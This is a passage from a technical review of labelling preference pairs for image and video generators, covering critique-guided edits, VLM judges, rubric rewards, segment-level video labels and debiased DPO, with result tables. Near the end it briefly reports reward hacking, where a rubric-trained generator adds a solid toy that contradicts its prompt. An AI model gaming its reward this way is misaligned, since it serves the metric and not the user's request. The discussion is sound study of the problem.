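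When Liu and colleagues compared captions for only one image of each pair, the GenEval score fell to 4.7. Both sides of that comparison use the same noisy image, so it is as closely matched as possible. Similarity alone evidently doesn't make a pair safe to train on, which fits language-model research that attributes likelihood displacement to responses that are too similar.

### Edits that change too much

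ControlNet may change more than it was instructed to. If it also turns the blue door grey, the label applies to the door as well as to the bicycle. ImageReward can't penalise an edit for this, since it scores the two images separately.

A single unwanted change does little harm, but an editing model tends to repeat the same changes. Suppose that ControlNet raises colour saturation by 0.1 in every edit. If the edited image always won, the winners would be 0.1 more saturated than the losers. If edits win 60% of the time, regardless of saturation, the average difference is only 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. Including pairs in which the edit loses therefore limits how much the generator learns from ControlNet's repeated changes. This helps less if ImageReward scores saturated images higher, because the most saturated edits would then win more often.

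*ArtiFix* (2026), which repairs flawed regions in generated videos, guards against excessive editing more directly. Its program redraws each flawed region up to four times, and a video model scores the results by answering yes-or-no questions. Each score is the probability that the video looks real multiplied by the probability that it has no artefact. *ArtiFix* drops pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.05 as near ties.

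*ArtiFix* also drops a pair if the winner is clearly less similar to the original video than the loser, so that training doesn't reward rewriting the region. The remaining pairs train the model that makes the repairs, not the original video generator. RPO could use a similar filter, but because its pairs always include the original, the filter would need an absolute limit on how much an edit may differ from the original.

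### The training results

Zhao and colleagues made 100,000 RPO pairs and used them to continue training generators that they had already tuned on 100,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs.

| Training pairs | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, 100,000 human-labelled | 0.278 | 20.66 | 0.2650 | 6.044 |
| SD 1.5, 200,000 human-labelled | 0.364 | 20.74 | 0.2657 | 6.088 |
| SD 1.5, 100,000 human-labelled, then RPO | 0.440 | 20.75 | 0.2663 | 6.113 |
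| SD 1.5, 100,000 ImageReward-labelled | 0.391 | 20.45 | 0.2645 | 6.097 |
| SD 1.5, 100,000 ImageReward-labelled, then RPO | 0.525 | 20.54 | 0.2660 | 6.105 |
| SDXL, 100,000 human-labelled | 0.918 | 21.92 | 0.2706 | 6.566 |
| SDXL, 100,000 human-labelled, then RPO | 0.935 | 21.89 | 0.2707 | 6.585 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding the RPO pairs worked at least as well as adding another 100,000 human-labelled pairs. That is encouraging for data that needed no new human labels, but the leads of 0.01 in PickScore and 0.0006 in HPSv2 are too small to mean much.

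The RPO pairs have their clearest lead on ImageReward, the scorer that ordered them. They raised the ImageReward score by 0.161, while the extra human-labelled pairs raised it by 0.085. Relabelling the original Pick-a-Pic pairs with ImageReward had a similar effect, so ImageReward's labels could explain the lead without the critiques or edits.

The PickScore results are more favourable to RPO. On the Pick-a-Pic pairs, ImageReward's labels raised PickScore much less than human labels did. The RPO pairs raised it by 0.09, about as much as the extra human-labelled pairs did. The edits may therefore have added something that relabelling existing images did not. A model trained on 200,000 ImageReward-labelled Pick-a-Pic pairs would have been a better comparison, but the paper does not report one.

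Training in two stages may have given RPO another advantage. If Zhao and colleagues copied the generator at the start of each stage to use as the reference model, as is usual, the RPO run got a new reference model for its second stage, while the run with 200,000 human-labelled pairs kept its original one. Kang and colleagues found that updating the reference model can raise scores by itself.

Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL on the RPO pairs changed its scores very little, and PickScore fell slightly. In an early draft, Zhao and colleagues concede that RPO did not significantly improve visual quality in general, though they think the model became better at connecting different elements of a prompt. In the later version, they say that RPO improved visual quality in the same examples. Selected pictures can't show which assessment is right without a blind comparison by people.

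The paper motivates RPO by arguing that opaque labels can lead to reward hacking or overfitting, but it measures neither. It used ImageReward to help choose the VLM, to order the pairs and to grade the results, so an error in ImageReward's scores could have affected all three. The other scores mostly rose as well, which is mildly reassuring. A test for overfitting would also need results from several points during training, and the paper gives only final scores.

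### Pairs that contradict their critique

In a test on 16,000 images, about 60% of the edits scored higher than the originals. Zhao and colleagues keep the other pairs too, with the original as the winner. This makes sense when the editor has damaged the image, because the generator learns to avoid the damage. But if ControlNet correctly painted the bicycle red and ImageReward gave the green one a higher score, the pair trains the generator to keep the fault that LLaVA-Critic found.

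How often this happens depends on ImageReward's accuracy on such pairs, which nobody has measured. Suppose it is 75%, whichever image is better. For edits to win 60% of the time, they would have to be better in 70% of cases, since 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60. ImageReward would then wrongly reject a good edit in 0.70 × 0.25 = 17.5% of all pairs, or 44% of the reversed ones. Other accuracies give very different results:

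| ImageReward's accuracy | Edits that are really better | Reversed pairs with the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 83% | 73% |
| 75% | 70% | 44% |
| 90% | 63% | 16% |

An accuracy of 65% would match ImageReward's agreement with its annotators on ordinary pairs. ImageReward might be more accurate on edited pairs, because any error that affects both versions equally cancels out, or less accurate, because the differences are smaller. People could check this by judging a few hundred reversed pairs.

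Dropping the reversed pairs would remove these contradictions, but the edited image would then be the preferred one in every pair, and the generator would learn more of the features typical of ControlNet's output.

### Editing without a critique

The ablation with GPT-4o shows that LLaVA-Critic's critiques led to higher-scoring edits, but Zhao and colleagues didn't train a generator on edits made without the critiques. They also don't report testing ControlNet with only the original prompt. That test matters because redrawing an image from its prompt gives the generator a second chance to get it right, even without editing instructions.

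Later work supplies parts of the missing evidence. Hu and colleagues had people compare the trained generators, but didn't use critiques to make their pairs. Studies by Reddy and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues used neither critiques of flaws nor human comparisons. Nobody seems to have had people blindly compare a generator trained on critique-guided edits with one trained on unguided edits.

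*LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) did compare the edits themselves. It started with 2,212 images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made for GenEval's prompts, 1,324 of which failed the test. One editing model, VAREdit, then received instructions from different sources. The generic instruction quoted the prompt and told the editor to make the image satisfy it. Other instructions came from a critic, Qwen3-VL, which is a newer relative of the VLM in RPO. The correct instructions came from GenEval's own records of what was wrong.

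| Source of the instructions | Failed images repaired | Correct images broken |
|---|---|---|
| Generic instruction | 246 | 63 |
| Critic | 226 | 23 |
| Critic trained on correct diagnoses | 420 | 18 |
| Correct instructions | 512 | 0 |

The generic instruction repaired slightly more images than the untrained critic, but the critic had the advantage of leaving most correct images alone. Overall, the two didn't differ significantly. The untrained critic named the right kind of error and the right object in only 39% of the failed images. Training it on correct diagnoses nearly doubled the repairs, so critiques can help a lot when they are accurate. LLaVA-Critic's accuracy in RPO is unknown, and GenEval covers only simple prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions.

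Even with correct instructions, the editor, VAREdit, failed to repair 61% of the faulty images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 68% of those from the stronger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It repaired only 19% of counting errors in the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images. In 9.5% of the images it failed to repair, the edit also broke a requirement that the original had met. RPO uses ControlNet as its editor instead, but if ControlNet has similar trouble with counting, RPO's pairs will rarely teach a generator to count.

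Regenerating the image from different noise repaired 16% of failures in a sample of 600 images. The untrained critic's edits repaired 226 images, or 17% of all failures, which is hardly better, partly because it generated edit requests for only about half of the failed images. However, regenerating wouldn't preserve the rest of the picture, so it couldn't supply the matched pairs that RPO is designed to produce.

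These counts come from GenEval's object detector, which also supplied the correct diagnoses for training the critic. To check them, Agarwal and colleagues had one person judge 40 repairs from each method without knowing which method had made them. That person confirmed 80% of the untrained critic's repairs and 60% of the trained critic's. After adjusting for this and subtracting the broken images, the researchers estimate 158 net corrections for the untrained critic and 234 for the trained one. The detector's counts would give 203 and 402.

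## Labelling by written criteria and vision-language judges

Rich Preference Optimization uses a VLM to criticise each image, but a reward model still decides which version wins. A VLM can also do the labelling itself. The simplest way is to show it both images and ask which is better. Alternatively, a language model can turn the prompt into questions such as "Is the door blue?", and the image with more correct answers wins. The VLM can also check each image against a rubric, a written list of criteria that can include things the prompt doesn't mention, such as lighting or deformed hands. Questions and rubrics produce a score for each item, while a direct comparison gives at most a written explanation.

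### Asking which image is better

In *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) used DPO to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on labels from each of six judges, five VLMs and HPSv2.1. People then ranked images from the six tuned models, using 100 prompts for each topic. The table gives average ranks for four of the judges, and lower is better.

| Labeller | Prompt match | Safety | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
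| HPSv2.1 | 2.35 | 2.39 | 2.21 |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 1.89 | 2.10 |
| Gemini Ultra | 2.54 | 1.64 | 2.44 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.5 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 2.70 |

HPSv2.1, by far the smallest of the six, produced the best prompt match but the worst safety. VLMs have improved a great deal since then. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on MMRB2, a set of 1,000 image pairs labelled by experts. Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the experts on 70.8% of pairs, compared with 59.8% for UnifiedReward, the highest-scoring trained reward model in the comparison.

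The order of two images can change the verdict of a judge that sees both. In Chen and colleagues' tests of how well images matched their prompts, InternVL-Chat picked the better image in 75.8% of pairs when it came first and 34.8% when it came second. The order therefore changed its verdict in at least 41% of pairs. A developer can run the judge on each pair in both orders and drop the pairs on which the verdict changes, but this doubles the compute.

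Scoring each image separately removes the order effect but produces ties. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open VLM, got only 26.5% of MMRB2 pairs right this way, or 58.0% if a tie counts as half, so it must have given both images the same score in 63% of pairs. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from scores that are too coarse, though Kao and colleagues take the 26.5% as a sign that such judges are unreliable. Breaking the judgement into many items gives finer scores.

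### Questions derived from the prompt

An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *AGFSync*, used question-based labels for Diffusion-DPO:

1. GPT-3.5 writes prompts in 12 categories, about 45,800 in all.
2. The generator makes eight images per prompt, with a little noise in the prompt's encoding to add variety.
3. Gemini Pro writes questions about each prompt whose correct answer is always "yes", and checks them for ambiguity.
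4. BLIP-2, an older VLM, answers the questions for each image. The percentage of correct answers is the question score.
5. The program computes a total of 0.35 × question score + 0.55 × CLIP score + 0.10 × aesthetic score.
6. The images with the highest and lowest totals become the winner and the loser.

The questions probably have more influence than their weight suggests. If a prompt has ten questions, one different answer changes the total by 3.5 points. The CLIP scores, which average only about 27, would have to differ by 6.4 points to cancel that.

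An and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on labels from different combinations of scores. They tested the resulting models on TIFA, a benchmark of 4,000 prompts with its own questions, and again used BLIP-2 to answer them.

| Labeller | Question score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 77.1 | 48.0 |
| Questions only | 77.4 | 45.7 |
| CLIP only | 77.7 | 47.3 |
| PickScore only | 78.0 | 47.8 |
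| Questions and aesthetic score | 77.2 | 48.2 |
| Questions, CLIP and aesthetic score | 78.7 | 49.1 |

Labels from questions alone raised the question score less than PickScore's labels did, and they made the images less attractive. This is possibly because a question score can take only a few values, so several of the eight images may tie for best or worst, making the choice among them arbitrary. The full combination did best on both measures, well ahead of every pair of scores, but each row comes from a single run, so some of that lead may be luck.

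The human evidence for this pipeline is limited. GPT-4 Vision preferred the tuned Stable Diffusion XL to the untuned one in 62% of comparisons. To check GPT-4 Vision's judgements, 58 students judged nine pairs, in all of which it had preferred the tuned models. They agreed with it 78% of the time on general preference, but nine pairs chosen this way can't show how often it wrongly favours the tuned model.

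*OSPO* (2025) reduces ties by using the judge's confidence. It scores each question as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", then averages these scores to rate the image. If two images pass a question about an umbrella with "yes" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, counting correct answers treats them as equal, but *OSPO* scores them 0.90 and 0.10 on that question.

### From questions to rubrics

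Questions taken from the prompt won't reveal a sixth finger unless the prompt mentions hands. *VisionReward* therefore uses a fixed list of 61 questions for images and 64 for videos, on topics such as composition, fidelity and physics. Annotators gave about five million answers to these questions. Two VLMs, one for images and one for videos, learned from a balanced sample of about 187,000 of those answers.

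*VisionReward* also has a stricter rule for choosing Diffusion-DPO pairs. It groups the questions into dimensions and keeps a pair only if the winner scores at least as well as the loser on every dimension. When the researchers picked video pairs by total score alone, the winner was worse on at least one dimension in 1,456 of 5,270 pairs, or 28%. Training the video generator CogVideoX-5B on those pairs lowered its prompt-match score from 1.733 to 1.697. Training on about the same number of pairs chosen by the stricter rule raised it to 1.766. Both runs reduced motion, but the stricter rule reduced it less. The model that labelled the pairs also produced all these scores.

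Other systems write a new rubric for each prompt. *RubricRL* (2025) has OpenAI's o4-mini write ten criteria, mark each as met or not, and average the marks. *WeLM-Image* (2026) weights the criteria and shows the judge all the images for a prompt together. Both use the result as a reward in reinforcement learning. *RubricRM* (2026) is better suited to fixed pairs, because one model writes a weighted rubric, scores both images on each item and outputs the preferred image. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses rubrics to choose DPO pairs and found this better than filtering by outcome alone, but its pairs are written answers from VLMs, not generated images.

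### Learning the rules from human choices

A rubric written by a language model may not match what people care about. AutoRubric-T2I tries to learn one from a small number of human choices:

1. The researchers select 256 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic or from HPSv3's data, favouring varied prompts and pairs that a reward model separates clearly.
2. Gemini-3-Flash receives both images and the human verdict, explains the verdict, and turns the explanation into general rules.
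3. A VLM judge checks every image against every rule. The score is the probability it gives to the answer "yes".
4. A regression gives each rule a weight and eliminates most of the rules.
5. Gemini-3-Flash examines 16 pairs that the weighted rules still rank wrongly and writes new rules to cover them.

Steps 3 to 5 run for up to ten rounds, and the researchers keep the rules that were most accurate on separate validation pairs.

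For the regression, let d_ij be the winner's score minus the loser's score on rule j in pair i, and let w_j be the rule's weight. The program looks for the weights that minimise

sum over pairs of −log sigmoid(sum over rules of w_j · d_ij) + λ · (sum over rules of |w_j|)

The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss that trains an ordinary reward model, but with only a few weights to learn. The second part, an ℓ1 penalty, adds λ to the loss for each unit of weight. A rule that improves the predictions by less than this penalty gets a weight of exactly zero, which removes most rules that repeat others. The program also discards rules with negative weights, since meeting them would lower an image's score. About 20 rules remain.

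The following example uses shortened versions of three of the rules that the method learned from HPSv3's data. The prompt and the judge's scores are invented. The prompt asks for a fox under a yellow umbrella. Image A is beautifully lit but has no umbrella, while image B has flatter light but shows both the fox and the umbrella.

| Rule | Weight | Image A | Image B | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
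| The lighting is realistic and sophisticated | 1.52 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.46 |
| The subject is coherent and intact | 1.32 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| All requested objects are present | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.30 |

Image A wins by 0.16 because its better lighting outweighs the missing umbrella. The sigmoid of 0.16 is 0.54, so the label is close to a coin toss. A developer could drop the pair or give it a soft label. A developer who cares more about the umbrella can raise the third weight above 0.76, which makes B the winner. If the program has stored the scores for each rule, the developer can relabel the whole dataset this way without running the VLM again.

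The list has 19 rules, some of which conflict. One, with a weight of 0.76, puts composition and atmosphere ahead of correct object counts when the image is much more beautiful. Another forbids leaving out requested objects to make a scene more attractive, but its weight is only 0.02. So the method shows the priorities in HPSv3's data but doesn't correct them.

### Accuracy and training results

The table shows how often each judge agreed with people. The rules in it come from Pick-a-Pic pairs. It leaves out PickScore and HPSv2 because their published Pick-a-Pic figures appear to be swapped when compared with Ma and colleagues' results.

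| Judge | MMRB2 | Pick-a-Pic | HPSv3 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 53.0 | 61.1 | 58.6 |
| HPSv3 | 59.4 | 67.3 | 74.0 |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8 | 68.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, comparing both images | 59.4 | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with learned rules | 62.4 | 63.2 | 61.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, comparing both images | 70.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash with learned rules | 71.4 | 70.3 | 66.8 |

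With the small VLM, the learned rules are more accurate than the trained reward models on MMRB2 but less accurate than HPSv3 and UnifiedReward on the two older test sets. The lead on MMRB2 is modest, since with 1,000 pairs each figure has a margin of error of about three points. The rules barely improve the accuracy of Gemini-3-Flash, most of which comes from the VLM itself. Their main benefit is to let a judge score images one at a time and break down each score, without losing accuracy.

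Kao and colleagues also started from AutoRule, an earlier method for text that weights all its rules equally, and added the components of their method one at a time. With HPSv3's data, accuracy on MMRB2 rose from 59.1% to 62.5%. The ℓ1 regression added only 0.1 points. Allowing only positive weights, writing new rules from the errors, and choosing varied starting pairs each added about a point.

To test the rules in training, they tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning with Flow-GRPO. TIIF and UniGenBench++ measure how well images follow instructions.

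| Reward | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Rules learned from HPSv3's data | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| Rules learned from Pick-a-Pic | 70.8 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 67.7 |

The learned rules did better than the reward model trained on the same data in every column, though some of that may come from Qwen3-VL-8B being a better base model. AutoRule's rules, which used the same VLM, scored 0.4 to 3.7 points lower than the learned rules. For each of 20 prompts, people saw four images, one from the untuned generator and one each from generators trained with a reward model, AutoRule and the learned rules. They picked the image from the learned-rules generator in 44.8% of 600 votes, against 25% by chance.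 That's encouraging, although 20 prompts is a small sample.

These results don't transfer directly to fixed pairs. Much of a rubric's advantage over HPSv3 may come from the unusual images that generators produce during reinforcement learning. For example, the generator trained on HPSv3 added a person to a picture that should have shown only a chef's hat behind a snowball. Such images are rarer in fixed pairs, so accuracy on ordinary images matters more, and the learned rules with the small VLM have no consistent lead on those.

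Labelling with rules is also slower. About 180,000 checks took 1.5 to 3 hours on four GPUs. At that speed, checking both images in 100,000 pairs against 20 rules would take about 33 to 67 hours, which is still practical for a dataset that needs labelling only once.

### Combining a rubric with a preference model

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues combine a preference model with written rubrics because each catches things the other misses. The preference model was trained on about five million votes from LMArena (also called Arena), each comparing two images. The main rubric is a checklist of about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt, answered by a vision-language model. A second checklist penalises unrequested additions, but only for prompts that call for strict adherence. A prompt such as "a country road in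 an Impressionist style" is looser, so adding a few flowers is acceptable.

For each signal, the program subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, then adds the signals with equal weight. It also uses detectors to veto known tricks, such as unrequested garbled text, but gives images no bonus for avoiding them. For example, an image that scores +1.5 on preference and +0.5 on the checklist has a total of 2.0, but if a detector finds garbled text, the preference score drops to zero and the total to 0.5.

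Training again uses reinforcement learning. The table shows how often two VLM judges preferred each tuned version of FLUX.2-dev, a large open generator, to the untuned one.

| Training signal | Wins by Gemini-3.5-Flash (%) | Wins by GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist only | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Preference and checklist | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| The same, plus the check for additions | 64.2 | 56.1 |
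| The same, plus vetoes | 63.5 | 56.7 |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0 | 57.2 |

Training on the checklist alone made the generator clearly worse overall, washing out detail and dropping requested scenery, while training on preference alone made it drift towards generic decoration. Both judges preferred the generator trained on the two together to the untuned one. The results held when PickScore replaced the Arena preference model, with the final version winning 62.6% and 62.3% of comparisons.

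Arena's users then compared the finished generators blind. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202, equivalent to winning about 60% of comparisons with the untuned version. Ideogram 4, already the best open generator on the leaderboard, rose from 1,204 to 1,224, equivalent to winning about 53%. These are among the strongest results from human evaluation for any method in this field. But users didn't compare generators trained on preference alone or on the checklist alone, so the evidence for what each signal contributes still comes from VLMs.

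A developer could rank images for Diffusion-DPO with the same combined score. A checklist alone has the same weakness on fixed pairs, since question-only labels lowered the aesthetic score in AGFSync. The vetoes are harder to transfer because Ban and colleagues designed them after examining the failures of a trained generator. Someone working with fixed pairs would have to train once, inspect the images, relabel and train again.

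### Judging video one second at a time

*DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag et al., 2025) tested VLM labels on fixed pairs of videos. The work was motivated by the fact that human labellers often prefer slower clips, because generators make clean slow-motion clips more easily than clean clips with a lot of movement. On one benchmark, ordinary DPO with human labels lowered the measured amount of motion from 83.7 to 72.6.

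To avoid this, DenseDPO adds noise to a real video and has the generator denoise it twice with different random noise. The two resulting clips share their motion but differ in detail. Because they line up in time, a labeller can compare them one second at a time. In more than 60% of pairs, each clip won at least one segment. If clip A is better for three seconds but a hand then loses its shape, a single label in A's favour also rewards the deformed hand. DenseDPO instead calculates a margin for each segment, multiplies it by the sign of that segment's label, and uses the sum in the usual loss.

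Shorter segments also make the judge's task easier. The table gives the percentage of human verdicts that each judge predicted.

| Judge | One-second segments | Five-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 61.2 | 51.2 |
| VideoReward | 71.9 | 59.7 |
| VisionReward | 72.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT o3 | 70.0 | 53.5 |
| GPT o3, majority vote over segments | – | 70.6 |

GPT o3 was barely better than guessing on whole clips, but its accuracy reached 70.6% when it judged each segment separately and a majority vote decided the result. The specialised judges also improved on short segments, so the gain comes more from the shorter task than from GPT o3's reasoning.

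The researchers then trained on the different labels and scored the results with VisionReward:

| Labels | Prompt match | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| GPT o3, whole clips | 0.759 | 0.284 | 0.506 | 0.621 |
| VisionReward, whole clips | 0.785 | 0.347 | 0.521 | 0.622 |
| GPT o3, segments | 0.842 | 0.368 | 0.598 | 0.672 |
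| Human, segments | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| Human, segments, 20% reversed | 0.846 | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.678 |

Training on GPT o3's segment labels produced 77% of the improvement in prompt match that training on human labels did, 96% of the improvement in visual quality and 88% in consistency. However, GPT o3 labelled 5.5 times as many videos, and doubling the number of human labels improved every score further. The results with GPT o3's labels closely match those from the smaller human set with a fifth of its labels reversed, so the extra data seems to have made up for many of the labelling errors. Wu, Kag and colleagues report human comparisons of DenseDPO with ordinary DPO, but they give only VisionReward's scores for the version trained on GPT o3's labels.

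### How much a written reason explains

A judge's explanation can sound plausible without describing what decided the verdict. When InternVL-Chat changes its choice because the images have swapped places, an explanation about colour or composition can't fully account for that choice. This evidence about explanations is indirect and comes from a 2024 model, but sensitivity to image order hasn't disappeared entirely, since Ban and colleagues still run their comparisons with the untuned generator in both orders.

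AutoRubric-T2I tells Gemini-3-Flash which image people chose before asking it to explain why, so the explanations are guesses at people's reasons. The regression then tests whether the resulting rules predict people's choices, which is a stronger check than explanations normally get. But a rule can predict choices without being the reason for them. If newer generators produce both better lighting and better hands, a rule about lighting may predict choices that people made because of the hands.

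The breakdown of a rubric score shows how the label was decided, since the weighted scores add up to the total that determines the winner. But each score comes from a VLM that is as hard to interpret as PickScore. In the fox example, the judge might give image A 0.9 for an intact subject partly because the picture is beautiful. A developer could test for this by editing out image B's umbrella and checking whether only the score for requested objects falls.

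The weights can also mislead, because a rule with a high weight may affect few labels. Among the rules that Qwen3-VL-32B learned from Pick-a-Pic, one about glass sculptures has the second-highest weight, 1.70. The judge is instructed to answer "yes" when a rule concerns something the prompt doesn't mention, so this rule should have almost no effect on other prompts. To find out what decided the labels, a developer has to look at each rule's contribution to each pair.

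Training on a rubric can also lead to reward hacking. One of Ban and colleagues' prompts asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator trained on both preference and the checklist added a solid wooden horse to the table, which made the toy easier to recognise but contradicted the prompt. Rewarding images for passing the detectors, instead of using the detectors as vetoes, lowered the win rate from 63.5% to 52.6%. The drop is consistent with their concern that a generator will learn to pass the detectors without improving the image, although they don't show that this was the cause. The risk is smaller with fixed pairs, but images with oversized or duplicated objects will still win more often if they pass more checks.

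A rubric can't score criteria that nobody wrote down, and some faults persist even when a written criterion covers them. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their best generator without vetoes and found two recurring faults, garbled text and photorealism where the prompt asked for another style. The second recurred even though the checklist already asked whether requested styles were present. Adding detectors for both faults produced more wins on clean text, but clear losses to the untuned generator rose from 204 to 234 in 1,000 prompts, and only 92 of the 234 were on prompts that had also produced clear losses before. Training also damaged Ideogram 4's ability to render text, so they had to add a separate reward for it. They note that no human annotators checked the checklist's 182,000 questions, so some of the criteria may be wrong.

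## Human corrections and pairs ordered by construction

A VLM or a reward model can label a whole dataset, but it repeats the same mistakes across pairs. To rely on it less, a developer can have people label a small share of the pairs and use their labels to correct the model's labels on the rest. A developer can also build each pair so that one output is better by design, for example by pairing a good video with a damaged copy.

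### Why mixing human and machine labels isn't enough

Pham and colleagues propose a correction method called debiased DPO (DeDPO). Their baseline, whose experiments appeared in the section on overfitting, trains on human labels for some pairs and machine labels for the others.

Suppose that many pairs contain one photorealistic image and one that looks like a painting. People prefer the photorealistic image in 70% of these pairs, but the VLM prefers it in only 20%. The baseline gives equal weight to the average loss on each kind of label, so its loss is lowest when the model gives the photorealistic image a probability of (0.7 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.45. The generator then learns to favour paintings, although most people prefer the photorealistic image. Adding more VLM-labelled pairs doesn't help, because the VLM prefers the photorealistic image in only 20% of those too.

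In DeDPO, the machine labels every pair, including those that people have labelled. The loss is then

average loss over all pairs with machine labels + (average loss over the human-labelled pairs with human labels − average loss over the same pairs with machine labels)

The part in brackets measures how far the machine's labels differ from people's where both are available. In the example, adding the correction of 0.7 − 0.2 to the machine's 0.2 gives the human figure of 0.7.

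If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, the machine-label loss on them equals, on average, the machine-label loss on the whole dataset. The two machine terms then cancel on average, leaving the loss that would result if people had labelled every pair. This holds however poor the VLM's labels are, which is why Pham and colleagues call the loss unbiased. The cancellation fails if people label only easy pairs that the VLM also gets right, because the correction is then close to zero and the VLM's errors on harder pairs remain.

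An unbiased loss can still be far off in any one sample. Among 1,250 human labels, a type of pair that makes up 1% of the data appears about 12 times, which is enough for only a rough correction. Pham and colleagues therefore don't claim that the correction is always harmless.

### Targets below 0 and above 1

The terms of the loss combine into a single soft-label loss with unusual targets. Let g be the machine's label for a pair, z the human's label (1 or 0), N the number of pairs and n the number that people labelled. The target is g for a pair without a human label, and for the others it is

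g + (N / n) · (z − g)

If people label a quarter of the pairs, N / n is 4. A machine label of 0.8 then becomes

- 0.8 + 4 × (0 − 0.8) = −2.4 if the human disagrees
- 0.8 + 4 × (1 − 0.8) = 1.6 if the human agrees

Although neither number is a valid probability, both make sense as part of an average. Take four similar pairs with machine labels of 0.8, one of which also has a human label. If the human disagrees with the machine label, the average target is (−2.4 + 3 × 0.8) / 4 = 0. If the human agrees, it is (1.6 + 3 × 0.8) / 4 = 1. The one human label therefore overrides the machine labels for the group as a whole. Machine labels still matter where they differ within a group, because they indicate which pairs are more clear-cut than the one a person judged.

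Such targets remove the floor under the loss. With m again standing for B times the margin, the loss for a target w is

log(1 + e^m) − w · m

This loss never falls below zero when the target w is between 0 and 1, but it can outside that range. With w = −2.4, it is about −24 when m is −10, and it keeps falling as m becomes more negative. With w = 1.6, it is about −6 when m is 10. A pair with w = −2.4 also pulls on the generator with a strength of at least 2.4 throughout training, while an ordinary pair's pull never exceeds 1 and fades during training.

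This is harmless as long as the network treats similar pairs alike. If all four pairs in the group have the same m, their combined loss equals that of four ordinary pairs with a target of 0 or 1, so it can't go below zero. The loss can fall without limit only if the network gives the human-labelled pair a different m from its neighbours, which means memorising that pair.

The paper's theory rules this out by assuming that m stays between −M and M for some constant M. The guarantee weakens quickly as M grows, because the proof divides by sigmoid(M) · (1 − sigmoid(M)), which is 0.045 for M = 3 and 0.000045 for M = 10.

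Pham and colleagues fill each batch with equal numbers of pairs with and without human labels. This lowers the factor from 4 to 2, so the targets in the example become −0.8 and 1.2. These are less extreme but still outside the range, and the published pseudocode doesn't cap m. Short runs with small learning rates presumably limit it. Some memorising is still possible, though, because a run of standard length on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would use each of 1,250 human-labelled pairs about 51 times.

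The machine labeller must also be independent of the human labels. If it has already learned them, it will agree with every one, so z − g is zero and there is no correction. This is a problem for self-training, where the generator's own margins supply the machine labels, so Pham and colleagues prefer a pretrained VLM.

### How far a quarter of the human labels goes

The main experiments use 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic and 5,000 from HPSv2's training data. A quarter of each set uses human labels, and Qwen2.5-VL labels the rest. Its labels match people's on about 83% of the Pick-a-Pic pairs and 93% of the HPSv2 pairs. Pham and colleagues also tried other labellers, including SmolVLM (a small open VLM) and CLIP, whose labels matched people's only about half the time. The table gives average PickScores on new prompts, where "mixed" is the baseline and "corrected" is DeDPO.

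| Pairs and generator | 1,250 human labels only | 5,000 human labels | CLIP, mixed | CLIP, corrected | Qwen, mixed | Qwen, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, SD 1.5 | 21.76 | 21.88 | 21.46 | 21.90 | 21.71 | 21.91 |
| Pick-a-Pic, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.84 | 22.50 | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 |
| HPSv2 data, SD 1.5 | 21.61 | 21.61 | 21.53 | 21.60 | 21.69 | 21.66 |
| HPSv2 data, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.53 | 22.45 | 22.44 | 22.52 | 22.55 |

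On the Pick-a-Pic pairs, DeDPO with Qwen2.5-VL matched full human labelling on both generators. The HPSv2 data is a weaker test because 1,250 human labels did almost as well there as 5,000, which left little room for improvement.

The CLIP columns help check the theory, because if CLIP's labels are no better than coin tosses, the corrected loss should do about as well as the 1,250 human labels alone. It does in three of the four rows, but on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Pick-a-Pic pairs it reached 21.90, almost the same as with Qwen2.5-VL. Information from the machine labels can't easily explain that result. The correction also increases the influence of human-labelled pairs on the generator, which may have helped by itself. Training on the 1,250 human labels alone with a higher learning rate would test this.

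Because PickScore had also selected the 5,000 pairs, the researchers repeated the test on a random 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic and counted how often each of four models had the highest ImageReward score for a prompt:

| Labels | SD 1.5 (%) | PixArt-Σ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, a quarter of the pairs | 19.1 | 19.0 |
| Human and Qwen, mixed | 23.1 | 22.2 |
| Human and Qwen, corrected | 28.7 | 28.7 |
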